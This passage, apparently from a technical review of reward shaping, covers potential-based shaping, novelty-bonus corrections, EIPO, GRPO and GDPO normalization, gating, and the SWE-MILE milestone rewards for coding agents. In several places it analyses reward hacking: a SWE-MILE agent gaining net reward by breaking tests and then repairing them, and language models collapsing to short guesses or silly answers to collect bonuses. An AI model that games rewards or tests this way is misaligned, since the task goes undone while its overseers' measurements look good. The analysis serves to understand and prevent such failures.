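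The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same for the task reward as the designer wrote it, including any mistakes in that reward. In the NetHack case, converting Motif's reward into a potential would not have changed how attractive the faulty check made hallucinating the oracle.

### In what sense the form is necessary

The theorem also has a converse. Among added rewards that depend only on a single transition, the potential-based form is the only one that is safe in every possible task, apart from changes such as multiplying all rewards by the same positive number. Any other such reward changes the best policy in some task, though perhaps not in the designer's own. As Bahrpeyma explains, the converse therefore doesn't mean that every other added reward is harmful, although people sometimes read it that way.

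Suppose the agent receives 0.005 for every step it spends in the loop and no bonus anywhere else. Circling forever is worth 0.5. A goal ten steps away is worth 0.904, so the best policy is still to go there. But a goal a hundred steps away is worth only 0.366, so the best policy is to circle. A designer who doesn't know how far away the goal is can't tell whether this bonus will change the best policy, whereas a potential-based bonus leaves it unchanged at any distance.

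Giving each bonus only once doesn't solve the problem either. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards written by language models, notes that a one-time milestone bonus stops the agent from collecting the reward repeatedly but can still change which path it prefers. For instance, the agent in the loop example might get a one-time bonus of 0.1 for picking up a key that lies two steps off the route and isn't needed for the task. Fetching the key makes the trip four steps longer and reduces the task return from 0.904 to 0.869, but the bonus, discounted by one step, adds 0.099, so the detour gives a higher total return. If carrying the key instead raised the potential by 0.1, the agent would gain about 0.1 on picking it up and lose the same amount, after discounting, when the episode ended and the potential returned to zero.

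The potential may change during training, as it does when the agent or another model is learning it. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee still holds if each step uses the potential of s at the time the agent leaves it and the potential of s′ at the time the agent arrives there. The terms then cancel as before. Bahrpeyma warns that the guarantee can fail when an algorithm stores old steps and reuses them. If the algorithm recomputes Φ(s′) with a newer potential but keeps the old Φ(s), the terms no longer match and the proof doesn't apply.

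### The potential where an episode ends

In an episode that stops after N steps, the added rewards sum to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The agent's actions help determine the final state s_N, so a nonzero potential there can favour one ending over another.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two endings, each one step away from a state with potential 0. One ending has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The other has no task reward and a potential of 1,000. With γ at 0.99, the totals are:

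| Ending | Task reward | Potential | Total if the potential stays | Total if it becomes zero at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable | 100 | 10 | 109.9 | 100 |
| Worthless | 0 | 1,000 | 990 | 0 |

With these potentials, the agent prefers the worthless ending whenever the discount factor γ is above 10/99 (about 0.10), as it nearly always is in practice.

Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the added reward on the final step. That doesn't work, because the designer may have assigned the potential of 1,000 to the state just before the worthless ending. The agent then collects 990 on entering that state, and no later step subtracts it. Keeping the formula on the final step and setting the last state's potential to zero fixes this. The final step then subtracts 1,000, which after one step of discounting is 990 and cancels the earlier gain.

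A state needs a potential of zero only in episodes that end there. When the agent passes through, the state can keep its usual potential. This matters with time limits, because an episode may time out in any state. If the algorithm follows the advice of Pardo and colleagues and adds an estimate of the reward that would have followed a timeout, the designer should leave the potential unchanged there. An estimate learned from the combined reward already has the potential subtracted, so setting the potential to zero would subtract it twice.

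The original loop example is an instance of this failure. If every state has a potential of −2, the formula gives a constant bonus of 0.02 per step, since 0.99 × (−2) + 2 = 0.02. In a task that never ended, this bonus would have been harmless, because every policy would have collected the same 2.0. It caused a problem because reaching the goal ended the episode while the potential was still −2. If the designer sets the goal's potential to zero, the added reward on the last step is 2.0 instead of 0.02. Walking straight to the goal is then worth 2.904, and circling is still worth 2.0.

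A small change in how a program handles the last step can therefore determine whether the theorem applies. Bahrpeyma notes that a potential learned from data is not guaranteed to be zero at the end, so the programmer has to enforce this.

### Novelty bonuses depend on history

The 1999 theorem covers added rewards that depend only on a single transition. Most novelty bonuses don't fit this description. If an agent receives a bonus of 1/n on its nth visit to a room, entering through the same door gives a reward of 1 the first time and 0.5 the second. A potential that depends only on the state gives the same reward both times, so no such potential can reproduce the bonus.

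According to Forbes and colleagues, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed an early general method in 2015 for converting such bonuses into a form that preserves the best policy, but Behboudian and colleagues proved in 2022 that the method doesn't work. It preserves the best first action of an episode, but later actions may be worse for the task.

The cancellation itself doesn't require the potential to depend on the state. It works for any sequence of numbers Φ₀, Φ₁, …, Φ_N, including numbers that depend on everything the agent has done. From step t onwards, the added rewards sum to

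γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φ_t

Forbes and colleagues prove that the best policies stay the same if the expected value of this expression doesn't depend on the action the agent takes at step t. An ordinary potential that is zero at the end of the episode meets this boundary condition, because the agent is already in state s_t when it chooses its action. If the potential depends on history, the designer has to check that the condition holds.

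### Subtracting the bonuses later

Potential-based intrinsic motivation, or PBIM, is a conversion that meets the condition. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* starts from the observation that any sequence of bonuses is already a difference of potentials. Let U_t be the discounted sum of all bonuses from step t to the end of the episode. The bonus at step t is then

F_t = U_t − γU_{t+1}

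which is the potential form with Φ_t = −U_t. Nobody has to know U_t in advance, because the agent only needs to receive F_t.

On its own this changes nothing, and the boundary condition fails because future bonuses depend on what the agent does next. PBIM meets the condition by giving the agent its usual bonuses until the last step of the episode, then subtracting all of them, adjusted for discounting. Suppose an episode lasts four steps and the first three bring bonuses of 1, 0.5 and 0.33. With γ at 0.99, their discounted total is 1.82. The last step brings −1.88, which is worth −1.82 from the start of the episode, so the discounted bonuses sum to zero.

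At any point in the episode, the remaining added rewards sum to the negative of the bonuses the agent has already received, again adjusted for discounting. The agent's next action cannot change that sum. This argument requires that a bonus not depend on actions the agent takes after receiving it. The paper finds that this holds for most novelty bonuses, including ICM and RND, the two prediction-based bonuses in the Atari comparison. It doesn't generally hold for empowerment, which rewards the agent for reaching states from which its later actions have a large influence.

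The proof also requires that the episode end. In the loop example without a time limit, an agent that circles forever collects its 2.0 and never reaches the step that would subtract it, so PBIM gives no protection there.

Long episodes are a practical problem because the correction has to grow to make up for discounting. If the agent receives 0.02 on every step at a discount factor of 0.99, the last step of a 60-step episode must subtract 1.62. In a 500-step episode it must subtract about 300. Forbes and colleagues worry that a large penalty at the end teaches the agent that the places it reaches late in an episode are bad, even though those are often the places worth reaching in a task that needs exploration. A second version of PBIM therefore subtracts the average past bonus from every bonus, which makes the expected correction roughly zero. In their small-maze tests, the version without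 this adjustment sometimes never learned the task.

Generalized Reward Matching, or GRM, lets the designer choose when the subtraction happens. The designer specifies a share m(t, i) of the bonus from step i that the algorithm will subtract at step t. The converted reward is

F′_t = F_t − Σ γⁱ⁻ᵗ m(t, i) F_i

where the sum runs over all steps i up to and including t. The shares must satisfy two conditions. For each bonus they must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, so that the algorithm subtracts the whole bonus exactly once, and the algorithm may not subtract a bonus before the agent has received it. Forbes and colleagues prove that every reward built this way leaves the best policies unchanged, given the same restriction on bonuses that depend on later actions. They also prove that every potential-based reward that meets the boundary condition can be written in this form.

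A simple choice is to subtract each bonus after a fixed delay, or at the end of the episode if sooner. With no delay, each bonus cancels immediately and the agent gets no net bonus. With a delay longer than the episode, GRM is the same as PBIM. With a delay of ten steps, the algorithm cancels a bonus of 0.02 by subtracting 0.0221, so the corrections stay small however long the episode lasts. In the endless loop, the agent would gain 0.02 on each of the first ten steps and lose about 0.002 on every step after that, for a total of exactly zero, although the published proof doesn't cover endless episodes.

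The delay also determines how much the bonus can help. Forbes and colleagues explain that PBIM works partly because the agent takes a long time to learn that the bonuses are worth nothing in the end. Until then, the bonuses lead it to explore new places. With a short delay, the agent may learn this before it has explored enough to find the task reward.

Bahrpeyma describes a later method from the same group, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (2025), that doesn't need episodes to end. It uses the agent's own estimates of future task reward and future bonuses. If the bonuses would make an action that is worse for the task look as good as the best one, the method lowers the added reward for that action. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, it kept the benefit of the novelty bonus, while the earlier corrections did no better than exploring without one. But its guarantee relies on estimates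 that the agent has to learn, whereas PBIM and GRM need only a record of past bonuses. (A related approach, BAMDP shaping, defines the potential over what the agent has learned so far.)

### Potentials in language-model training

A correct potential can have no effect on a language model trained with GRPO. Suppose a designer adds a potential-based reward to each response's total, with no discounting and a potential of zero at the end. The addition sums to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the prompt. All responses in a group start from the same prompt, so they all receive the same addition, and subtracting the group's mean removes it.

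The effect is also limited when the algorithm credits each action with all the rewards that follow it. The potential then lowers the credit of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). This can make training less noisy, but on average it doesn't favour one action over another. An added reward can have more influence than this only if it violates the theorem's conditions.

*TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, has this difficulty. Its process reward is the change in a potential between two points in a response. The potential at each point is the outcome reward for a probe taken there. The paper proves the theorem for a potential that is zero at the end, but acknowledges that in practice the reward is applied to whole responses and rescaled by GRPO. It therefore calls the proof a "soundness argument" rather than a guarantee for the complete method.

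### SWE-MILE's milestone rewards

*SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026) applies the idea to agents that write software. An agent may take more than a hundred actions, such as searching for files, editing code and running tests, before it receives a single outcome reward of 1 or 0 depending on whether the final tests pass. This reward doesn't show which actions helped, so SWE-MILE adds a process reward for progress along the way.

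When the task is to fix a bug, the potential has two parts. The first measures how many of the relevant files the agent has found. A file counts 0.2 once its path appears in search results and 1.0 once the agent has seen its contents, and looking again adds nothing. The second is the share of failing tests the agent has fixed, with deductions for breaking tests that used to pass. The weights are 0.05 for the files and 0.2 for the tests, so a complete repair has a potential of 0.25. A second copy of the software environment replays the agent's edits and runs the tests in parallel, so that measuring progress doesn't slow the agent down.

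The process reward for each action is the change in potential, Φ_t − Φ_{t−1}. An agent that breaks a test and then repairs it loses and regains the same amount, which is the protection the theorem offers against loops. But Cui and colleagues describe the method only as "inspired by" the 1999 paper. They don't prove that it preserves the best policy, and several features of the method mean that it doesn't.

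One way a potential-based reward can change the best policy is if the potential doesn't return to zero at the end of the episode. Suppose a coding agent earns a task reward of 1 for passing all ten tests, which are all failing at the start. It can make a safe edit that repairs nine tests but can never repair the tenth, or try a rewrite that has a 10% chance of repairing all ten and otherwise changes nothing. Under the task reward alone, the rewrite is better, with an expected value of 0.10 against 0. Adding a potential of 0.2 times the fraction of tests passing makes the safe edit worth 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the rewrite only 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12. The rewrite is then better only if its chance of success exceeds 15%. Resetting the potential to zero at the end would make the rewrite the better choice again.

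The limits on large changes create another problem. They apply when the agent has to write a whole code repository, where the potential is the number of passing tests. For each action, SWE-MILE counts a gain of at most 3 tests and a loss of at most 6, and multiplies the result by 0.1. An agent that breaks 30 tests with one edit therefore loses only 0.6. If it then repairs them three at a time, it gains 0.3 on each of ten steps, or 3.0 in total. The software ends up as it was, but the agent has earned a net 2.4, more than the reward of 1 for completing the task. Like the bicycle, the agent can increase its total reward by going in a loop.

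SWE-MILE trains on a separate credit for each action instead of that total. The credit is the action's own change in potential plus a backward credit, which is 0.2 times the sum of later changes, each discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. This also departs from the theorem, which requires the agent to count later added rewards in full, but here it helps. In the example with 30 tests, the ten repairs add 0.35 to the credit of the edit that made them necessary, bringing it to about −0.25. Even if every later action earned the maximum of 0.3, the backward credit could reach only 0.54, which is less than the loss of 0.6. Training on this credit therefore discourages the edit that begins the loop.

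The limit on gains also favours working in small pieces. An edit that makes 30 tests pass receives a credit of 0.3. If the agent makes ten edits that fix three tests each, the first receives 0.63, including the backward credit. An agent could therefore learn to spread out its work, although the reported results don't suggest that this happened. On NL2Repo-Bench, a benchmark for writing whole repositories, agents trained with SWE-MILE took 90 turns on average, compared with 124 for agents trained with GRPO on the outcome reward.

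SWE-MILE also includes a format reward, which subtracts 0.25 from an action's credit when the agent's output has the wrong format. The same penalty applies when the agent tries to change protected test files. No later step cancels the penalty, so it isn't potential-based. This is the least worrying departure from the theorem, because the penalty could change the best policy only if a malformed or forbidden action were useful for the task, and the environment rejects and reverses forbidden changes.

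The influence of the added credit depends on the other attempts at the same task. SWE-MILE compares each attempt's outcome with the average of the others, then adds the milestone credit. If 1 of 16 attempts to fix a bug succeeds, each failed attempt has an outcome advantage of −0.067. An action in a failed attempt that repairs half of the failing tests receives +0.1, which outweighs the negative advantage, so training makes the action more likely. Cui and colleagues intended this, since a failed attempt may contain good work. When the task is to write a whole repository, training can also use a group in which every attempt fails, provided the attempts pass different numbers of tests. All of these attempts have an outcome reward of 0, so their outcome advantages are also 0 and the entire training signal comes from the milestone and format credits.

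Despite these departures, the added credit improved performance on the task. Cui and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model to fix bugs and tested it on two sets of real software problems, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. With milestone credit, the model solved 63.8% of Verified and 39.3% of Pro. The same training without milestone credit reached 59.4% and 34.7%, and removing only the backward credit gave 61.4% and 38.3%. They report no comparable tests that remove the format reward or the limits on large changes, or that reset the potential at the end.

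The designers still had to choose the weights on the two potentials. As they increased these weights, success rates rose and then fell, with a sharper decline when the weight on the tests became too large. Even a correct potential can slow learning, so the decline doesn't prove that the best policy had changed.

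## Letting the task reward control the weight of added rewards

A weight chosen by trial, as in SWE-MILE, may suit one stage of training and be wrong for the next. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot that is supposed to walk fast. A bonus for walking like a person may help while the robot is still falling over, but may later keep it from discovering a faster gait unlike a person's.

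The best argument for letting task performance set the weight of an added reward is that the algorithm already measures task return throughout training. Unlike a designer who fixes the weight λ in advance, it can therefore detect when the added reward has begun to do harm. Potential-based rewards avoid the choice of λ by leaving the best policy unchanged, but they don't necessarily help the agent find that policy. Lee and colleagues report that methods with this guarantee often do worse than training on the hand-designed bonus alone.

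### EIPO's second policy

Chen and colleagues built this idea into Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO) in 2022. EIPO trains a mixed policy, which receives the task reward and a novelty bonus, under a constraint:

maximize J_task(π_mixed) + J_added(π_mixed), subject to J_task(π_mixed) = the highest possible J_task

Here J_added already includes λ. The constraint makes avoiding dominance as defined a requirement of training, because a policy that satisfies it cannot have given up any task return for the bonus.

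Nobody knows the highest possible task return in advance. EIPO therefore trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses its return as an estimate. The algorithm then replaces the constraint with a multiplier α, which is never negative, and the mixed policy trains on

(1 + α) × task reward + added reward

After a round of training, the algorithm updates the multiplier with a small step size β:

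α ← α − β [J_task(π_mixed) − J_task(π_task-only)]

If the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy, α rises, which reduces the relative weight of the bonus. α falls when the mixed policy earns more.

In the earlier loop example, an agent with a bonus of 0.02 per step does best by circling forever, for a return of 2.0. Going to the goal returns 0.904(1 + α) + 0.191, which exceeds 2.0 once α is above 1. If the task-only policy has learned to reach the goal, it earns a task reward of 0.904 while the circling policy earns none, so α rises until going to the goal is the better choice. If neither policy has found the goal, both earn zero task reward and α doesn't change, so the agent keeps exploring at the current weight, as the designer would want.

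Because α cannot be negative, EIPO can reduce the bonus's weight relative to the task reward but cannot raise it above λ, which the designer still has to set.

The second policy makes training more complicated. To avoid collecting separate experience for each policy, EIPO assumes that the two behave similarly and trains each on experience the other has gathered, correcting for the difference. It alternates between updating the mixed policy and the task-only policy, switching when the current stage stops making progress. Switching at every iteration worked worse, probably because neither policy got enough training before the other changed.

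### Results on 61 Atari games

Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO on a map like their earlier example, with objects in the bottom corridor. The objects moved to random places at the start of each episode, so they always looked new. An agent trained on the sum of task reward and bonus tended to stay in the corridor. With EIPO, α fell for about the first half million steps, levelled off as the agent discovered the task reward, and rose after about a million steps as the agent focused on collecting it. EIPO also did slightly better than training on the task reward alone, possibly because some agents without a bonus never found the goal.

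They then ran each method at least five times on each of 61 Atari games, with RND as the novelty bonus. To compare two methods, they estimated the probability that one scores higher than the other on the same game, which doesn't measure how large the difference is. Adding the RND bonus in the usual way beat training on the task reward alone with a probability of 0.49, so on average it was no better than leaving the bonus out. For EIPO, the probability was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.67).

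Part of the improvement might have come from following the general rule that agents should explore less as they learn. Chen and colleagues therefore tested a bonus that shrank on a fixed schedule, much as some designers phase out process rewards for language models. EIPO beat the schedule with a probability of 0.59. In most games α rose during training, but in *Carnival* it fell near the end. This increased the bonus's relative weight, which a schedule that only shrinks the bonus cannot do, and the agent's score jumped at about the same time.

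A search for the best fixed weight on a handful of games found none that worked in all of them. Making the bonus about as large as the task reward helped a lot in *James Bond* but hurt in *Yars' Revenge*. A large bonus also beat a small one in *James Bond*, although researchers class it as easy to explore, so a game's apparent difficulty was a poor guide to the right weight. EIPO outperformed the individually tuned bonuses without being tuned for each game.

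EIPO's advantage came mainly from games in which an ordinary bonus does harm. In games where RND already helped, EIPO's average score was 436 on a scale based on the task-only agent, compared with 427 for RND with normalized task rewards. The confidence intervals overlapped almost completely. EIPO also performed less consistently with ICM, the bonus based on prediction error. Chen and colleagues suggest that the starting value and step size of α may need to be tuned for each bonus. If so, EIPO reduces the tuning needed but does not eliminate it.

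### A different standard for hand-designed rewards

Lee and colleagues' Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization (HEPO) applies the same kind of multiplier to hand-designed rewards for robots. Its second policy trains only on the hand-designed reward, and the main policy must earn at least as much task reward as the second. In many robot tasks an agent learns almost nothing from the task reward, so a policy trained only on it would set a very low standard. HEPO collects half of its experience with each policy at every iteration, so it doesn't need EIPO's switching rule.

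HEPO was tested on 29 simulated robot tasks, and people without expertise in reward design wrote rewards for some tasks. HEPO outperformed the standard algorithm with rewards written by experts, and it could reach expert-level task performance with the novices' rewards.

But the standard protects the task only if the policy that sets it is reasonably good at the task. In the loop example, a policy trained only on the bonus circles forever and earns no task reward. The main policy can then circle too without violating the constraint, so the constraint does not push α up. HEPO depends on the designer's bonus roughly encouraging the right behavior, while EIPO depends on an agent being able to learn something from the task reward.

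### Tuning a bonus to something other than the task

Many agents automatically adjust the weight on an added reward without using task return. One such reward is an entropy bonus, which encourages exploration by rewarding a policy for choosing actions randomly. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm for controlling robots, often includes a rule that raises the weight on this bonus when the policy's entropy is below a target and lowers it when the entropy is above the target. The rule keeps the agent's behaviour about as random as the designer specified, whether or not the randomness helps with the task.

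*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows how an entropy bonus can make the wrong action look best. In its example, an agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and a positive one to a bad state, and the agent then picks a second number there. In the good state, a number between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a reward of 1, and any other number gives −20. In the bad state, every number gives −1.

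The best policy for the task goes to the good state and then picks a number close to zero. But it must act precisely there, which earns little entropy. For numbers spread evenly over an interval, the entropy is the natural logarithm of the interval's length. Ignoring the slight discount, the totals with a weight of 1 on entropy are:

| State | Reward | Entropy of the second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
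| Good, choosing between −0.1 and 0.1 | 1 | ln 0.2 = −1.61 | −0.61 |
| Bad, choosing anything | −1 | ln 2 = 0.69 | −0.31 |

The bad state therefore has the higher total, and SAC learned to go there. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), without the entropy objective, learned to go to the good state. More exploration would not have corrected SAC, because the bad state is better under the objective SAC maximizes. In this example, the good state has the higher total when the weight on entropy is below about 0.87, but a rule that adjusts the weight to meet an entropy target doesn't take this threshold into account. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for any task with continuous actions, one can add states that leave the best policy's return unchanged but make the entropy-seeking agent behave like the worst policy.

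The same pattern appeared in simulated control problems. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor with realistic physics and controlling a four-legged robot. With a simplified model of the quadrotor, SAC learned quickly. It also beat PPO on three other tasks. In one of these, the agent had to get around a wall, and randomness kept SAC from converging on a poor solution.

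To test their explanation, Zhang and colleagues trained SAC with two estimates of each action's value, one with the entropy bonus and one without. In states where the two differed too much, the agent followed the estimate without entropy. This improved performance on the vehicle and the quadrotor. The modification removes the bonus only in states where it conflicts with the task, whereas EIPO's multiplier and an entropy target each set one weight for every state. However, comparing the estimates across all actions becomes impractical in larger problems, and Zhang and colleagues don't propose the modification as a general algorithm.

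### Separate policies for exploring and for the task

A designer can also use the added reward to guide the collection of experience while keeping it out of the policy that performs the task. DeepMind's Never Give Up, an Atari agent from 2020, trains a family of policies with different weights on a novelty bonus. One policy has a weight of zero and learns from the experience the others collect. Its successor, Agent57, adds a component that chooses which policy plays next based on each policy's recent game scores. Agent57 therefore also lets task return set the weight, but it selects from a fixed list, whereas EIPO adjusts α continuously. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a common Atari test set.

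Separation removes the bonus from the final policy's objective, but the bonus still affects the data that policy learns from. If the exploring policy in the loop example circles forever, the task policy's training data never includes the goal, so it cannot learn to reach it. Even if the exploring policy finds the goal, most of its experience may come from states the task policy would never visit, and learning well from another policy's behaviour is difficult.

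Decoupled reinforcement learning, which Lukas Schäfer and colleagues proposed in 2021, addresses this by penalizing the exploring policy for behaving too differently from the task policy. Chen and colleagues adapted it to RND and found that it was no better than an ordinary bonus at beating the task-only agent. In the games where exploration helped most, it scored 1.54 and EIPO scored 436 on the same scale. A plausible reason is that an explorer cannot go very far if it has to stay close to a policy that has not found the reward. This was a single adaptation with one set of choices, so it is little evidence about Never Give Up or Agent57, but it does suggest that EIPO succeeds because of its constraint on task return and not merely because it uses two similar policies.

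### Strict priority

In lexicographic reinforcement learning, the designer ranks the rewards, and the algorithm optimizes the second only among policies that are best, or nearly best, on the first. This removes the need to set relative weights. EIPO's ideal constraint has the same effect, because the bonus can affect only the choice among policies that maximize task return. Andre and Teller approximated this ordering for their soccer team by setting the weights so far apart that smaller achievements could hardly ever outweigh a goal.

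With discounting, an added reward has very little effect under a strict ordering. If the goal is ten steps away and γ is 0.99, arriving one step late lowers the task return from 0.904 to 0.895. A strict ordering would rule out that delay, however large the bonus for it. A tolerance of 0.01 in task return would permit one extra step but not two. Some tolerance is necessary in practice anyway, because return estimates are noisy and two policies almost never tie exactly. The designer has to choose the tolerance, but its meaning is clearer than that of λ because it is the amount of task return the agent may give up.

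### Why lower weights fail in language models

A task-controlled weight is harder to implement with GRPO because GRPO rescales rewards within each group of responses. In the earlier example with two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, totals of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2.

Liu and colleagues proposed Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) in January 2026 to preserve this difference. GDPO normalizes each reward separately, multiplies it by its weight and then adds the results:

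A_i = w₁ (r_i1 − mean₁) / std₁ + w₂ (r_i2 − mean₂) / std₂

Totals of 0 and 2 now lead to advantages of −1.41 and 1.41, while totals of 0 and 1 still lead to −0.71 and 0.71. A final normalization over the whole batch keeps the advantages at a stable size. When Liu and colleagues trained a small model to use software tools, its average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted outputs was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. When they kept GRPO but left out its division by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format.

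Normalizing each reward separately makes the signal more precise, but it doesn't give the task priority. Liu and colleagues rewarded a seven-billion-parameter model for answering mathematics problems correctly and for staying under 4,000 tokens, which is much easier. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit, and its behaviour changed clearly only at 0.25. They describe the easier reward as dominating "regardless of the assigned weights", which slightly overstates the result, since a low enough weight did have an effect.

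In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) explain why training favors the easy reward. In their model, one kind of response always earns the added reward, and another aims for the task reward but sometimes fails. If the rewards count equally, the reliable kind has the higher expected total. They prove that GRPO's average updates then lead the model to choose the reliable kind almost always, even if the model starts out strongly preferring the task. The result covers every rule that treats the two rewards alike, as long as earning either one is better than earning neither.

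A smaller weight on the added reward would fix the expected total, but GRPO's rescaling cancels that weight whenever every response to a problem is wrong. Even a tiny brevity bonus then favours short wrong answers as strongly as a large one would.

Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately silly bonus for negative answers to mathematics problems, only about 5% of which had negative solutions. A model with 1.7 billion parameters eventually gave negative answers almost every time at every weight they tried, from 0.1 to 0.5. Its reward for correctness fell to 0.02 or 0.03, compared with 0.31 for a model trained on correctness alone. A model with 4 billion parameters avoided this failure at a weight of 0.1, so whether a weight is safe may depend on the model.

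They also tested a constraint enforced with a multiplier, loosely similar to EIPO's, and it collapsed at both model sizes. GRPO's rescaling is a likely cause. When every response in a group fails, the task reward is zero however large its multiplier is, so GRPO normalizes only the added rewards. EIPO's results on Atari therefore don't automatically transfer to language models trained this way.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

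A more reliable remedy for language models is a conditional reward, or gate, which adds the extra reward only when the task reward passes a threshold. Liu and colleagues tested one that rewarded short responses only if they were correct. They measured accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, and on MATH, a larger and easier set of competition problems.

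| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | AIME accuracy | AIME over limit | MATH accuracy | MATH over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% | 93.6% | 26.0% |
| GRPO, any short response earns the bonus | 50.2% | 2.1% | 94.1% | 0.5% |
| GDPO, any short response earns the bonus | 53.1% | 0.2% | 93.9% | 0.1% |
| GRPO, only correct short responses earn it | 53.3% | 29.2% | 93.2% | 2.7% |
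| GDPO, only correct short responses earn it | 57.7% | 12.3% | 93.9% | 1.4% |

On AIME, the ordinary length reward almost eliminated long responses but left the model less accurate than before training. With GDPO and the gate, the model became more accurate than the original and still exceeded the length limit far less often. The 2.3-point gain in accuracy is small, since a year's AIME has only 30 problems. On MATH, where the model could already answer most problems briefly, the choice of method made little difference. The gate also made the weights more useful, since lowering the weight on length steadily increased the share of long responses.

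Li and colleagues use almost the same rule in Trust-Anchored Gating. With their settings, a wrong response earns 0, a correct long response 0.5 and a correct short response 1. They prove that with this rule, the task-seeking response in their model comes to dominate from any starting point, as long as it sometimes succeeds.

Their experiments show how much difference this can make. They added a bonus for responses under 200 tokens to the training of the four-billion-parameter model, and measured how often at least one of four attempts at a problem was correct:

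- With correctness alone, the model succeeded on 63.4% of problems and wrote 310 tokens on average.
- With the two rewards added together, it succeeded on 22.0% and wrote 9 tokens, usually a bare guess.
- With the gate, it succeeded on 58.1% and wrote 175 tokens.

The gate prevented the collapse, but performance was five percentage points lower than without the bonus. This still counts as mild dominance, though a designer might accept it for responses that are 44% shorter.

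A correct response should still receive some reward when it is long. When Li and colleagues rewarded only responses that were both correct and short, the model again learned to write nine-token guesses, because a guess was occasionally right and a long correct solution received nothing.

Thresholds work best when the task reward is binary. If a reward model grades responses on a continuous scale, a threshold of 0.5 with a bonus of 0.3 turns scores of 0.49 and 0.51 into 0.49 and 0.81, so a trivial difference in quality determines which response gets the bonus. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compared several thresholds in this setting and found that all of them did worse than ordinary GRPO and made responses too short. Multiplying the task score by a length factor worked better because the bonus then grew smoothly with quality. With binary rewards, the two methods are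 equivalent.

### When every response is correct

A gate blocks the added reward for wrong responses but does not limit it among correct ones. Metis-1.6's reward used such a gate and could still discourage long correct answers. *GDEPO* (2026) shows mathematically that when rewards are summed, the other rewards can give a correct response a negative advantage.

Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, calculate how severe this can be under GDPO, where a tiny difference in length score can count for more than a wrong answer. Suppose all eight responses to a problem are correct and one scores 0.01 lower on length than the rest. Normalization gives that response a score of −2.47. In a group with four wrong responses and four correct ones that get full marks for length, each wrong response scores −1.87.

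A four-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing, with gated rewards for length and, for writing, a quality score from a reward model. Removing all the gated rewards raised the mathematics score by 7.9 points but lowered the writing score by 5.3, so neither keeping nor dropping them suited both tasks.

CONCUR extends the task's priority to every pair of responses in a group. It changes each gated reward's normalized score as little as possible while meeting two conditions: a response with a higher task reward cannot get a lower score, and in the default version, all responses with the maximum task reward get the same score. CONCUR scored 48.8 in mathematics and 68.6 in writing, compared with 41.3 and 62.3 for GDPO. Halving the weight on the gated rewards helped mathematics far less than removing them did, because with any positive weight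 they still affect how responses are ranked when all of them are correct.

CONCUR improves results in mathematics but makes answers less concise. When every correct answer has the same task reward, CONCUR cannot favour a short correct answer over a long one, and the length score of correct answers fell during training. The remaining length reward only strengthens the preference for correct answers over wrong ones. Strict priority therefore nearly switches off the length reward in tasks with yes-or-no grading.

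### When the task is never solved

Gating also fails at the opposite extreme, when every response is wrong. None earns the added reward, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, reports that gating rewards for good working habits behind correctness stopped a model from exploiting them. Gating worked partly because the correctness score gave partial credit, so responses could often earn the added rewards. For tasks the model almost never solves, the guide recommends first training it on examples, giving partial credit or starting with easier problems.

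Gates are therefore a poor substitute for EIPO when an added reward is meant to encourage exploration. In the loop example, an agent that earned its novelty bonus only after reaching the goal would get no help in finding the goal. EIPO keeps the bonus until the task-only policy does better. Gates suit bonuses for qualities such as brevity, which have little value unless the answer is successful.

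*From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to learn from failed attempts without rewarding arbitrary parts of them. Another language model divides a known solution into four questions of increasing difficulty, the last of which is the original problem. The model in training answers all four in one response, but earns rewards only for the correct answers before its first mistake. If it gets only the third question wrong, its rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. This prevents it from earning rewards for later answers that it reached without solving the earlier steps. The algorithm compares responses separately on each question and assigns the resulting advantage only to the text that answers that question.

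With this rule, a four-billion-parameter model averaged 44.2% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.3% for GRPO. Rewarding every correct answer regardless of what came before gave an average of 41.9%, while showing the model all four questions and rewarding only the last answer gave 43.9%. Most of the improvement over GRPO may therefore come from showing the model a useful sequence of questions, and the prefix rule mainly helps by preventing the extra rewards from lowering the score.

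The rule also causes problems when one of the questions is badly written. An ambiguous second question can block credit for everything after it, including a correct answer to the original problem, so that the subgoals override the task reward. Jiang and colleagues limit the damage by giving the model the original problem alone in half of the attempts, where only the final answer counts.

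## Giving subgoals their own policies and controlling when they stop

With constraints, gates and separate normalization, the task reward and the added reward still compete to train the same policy. A hierarchy uses them to train different policies. The top-level policy receives the task reward and selects which subordinate policy to run. Each subordinate policy has a narrow goal, such as reaching a door, and returns control when it finishes or runs out of time.

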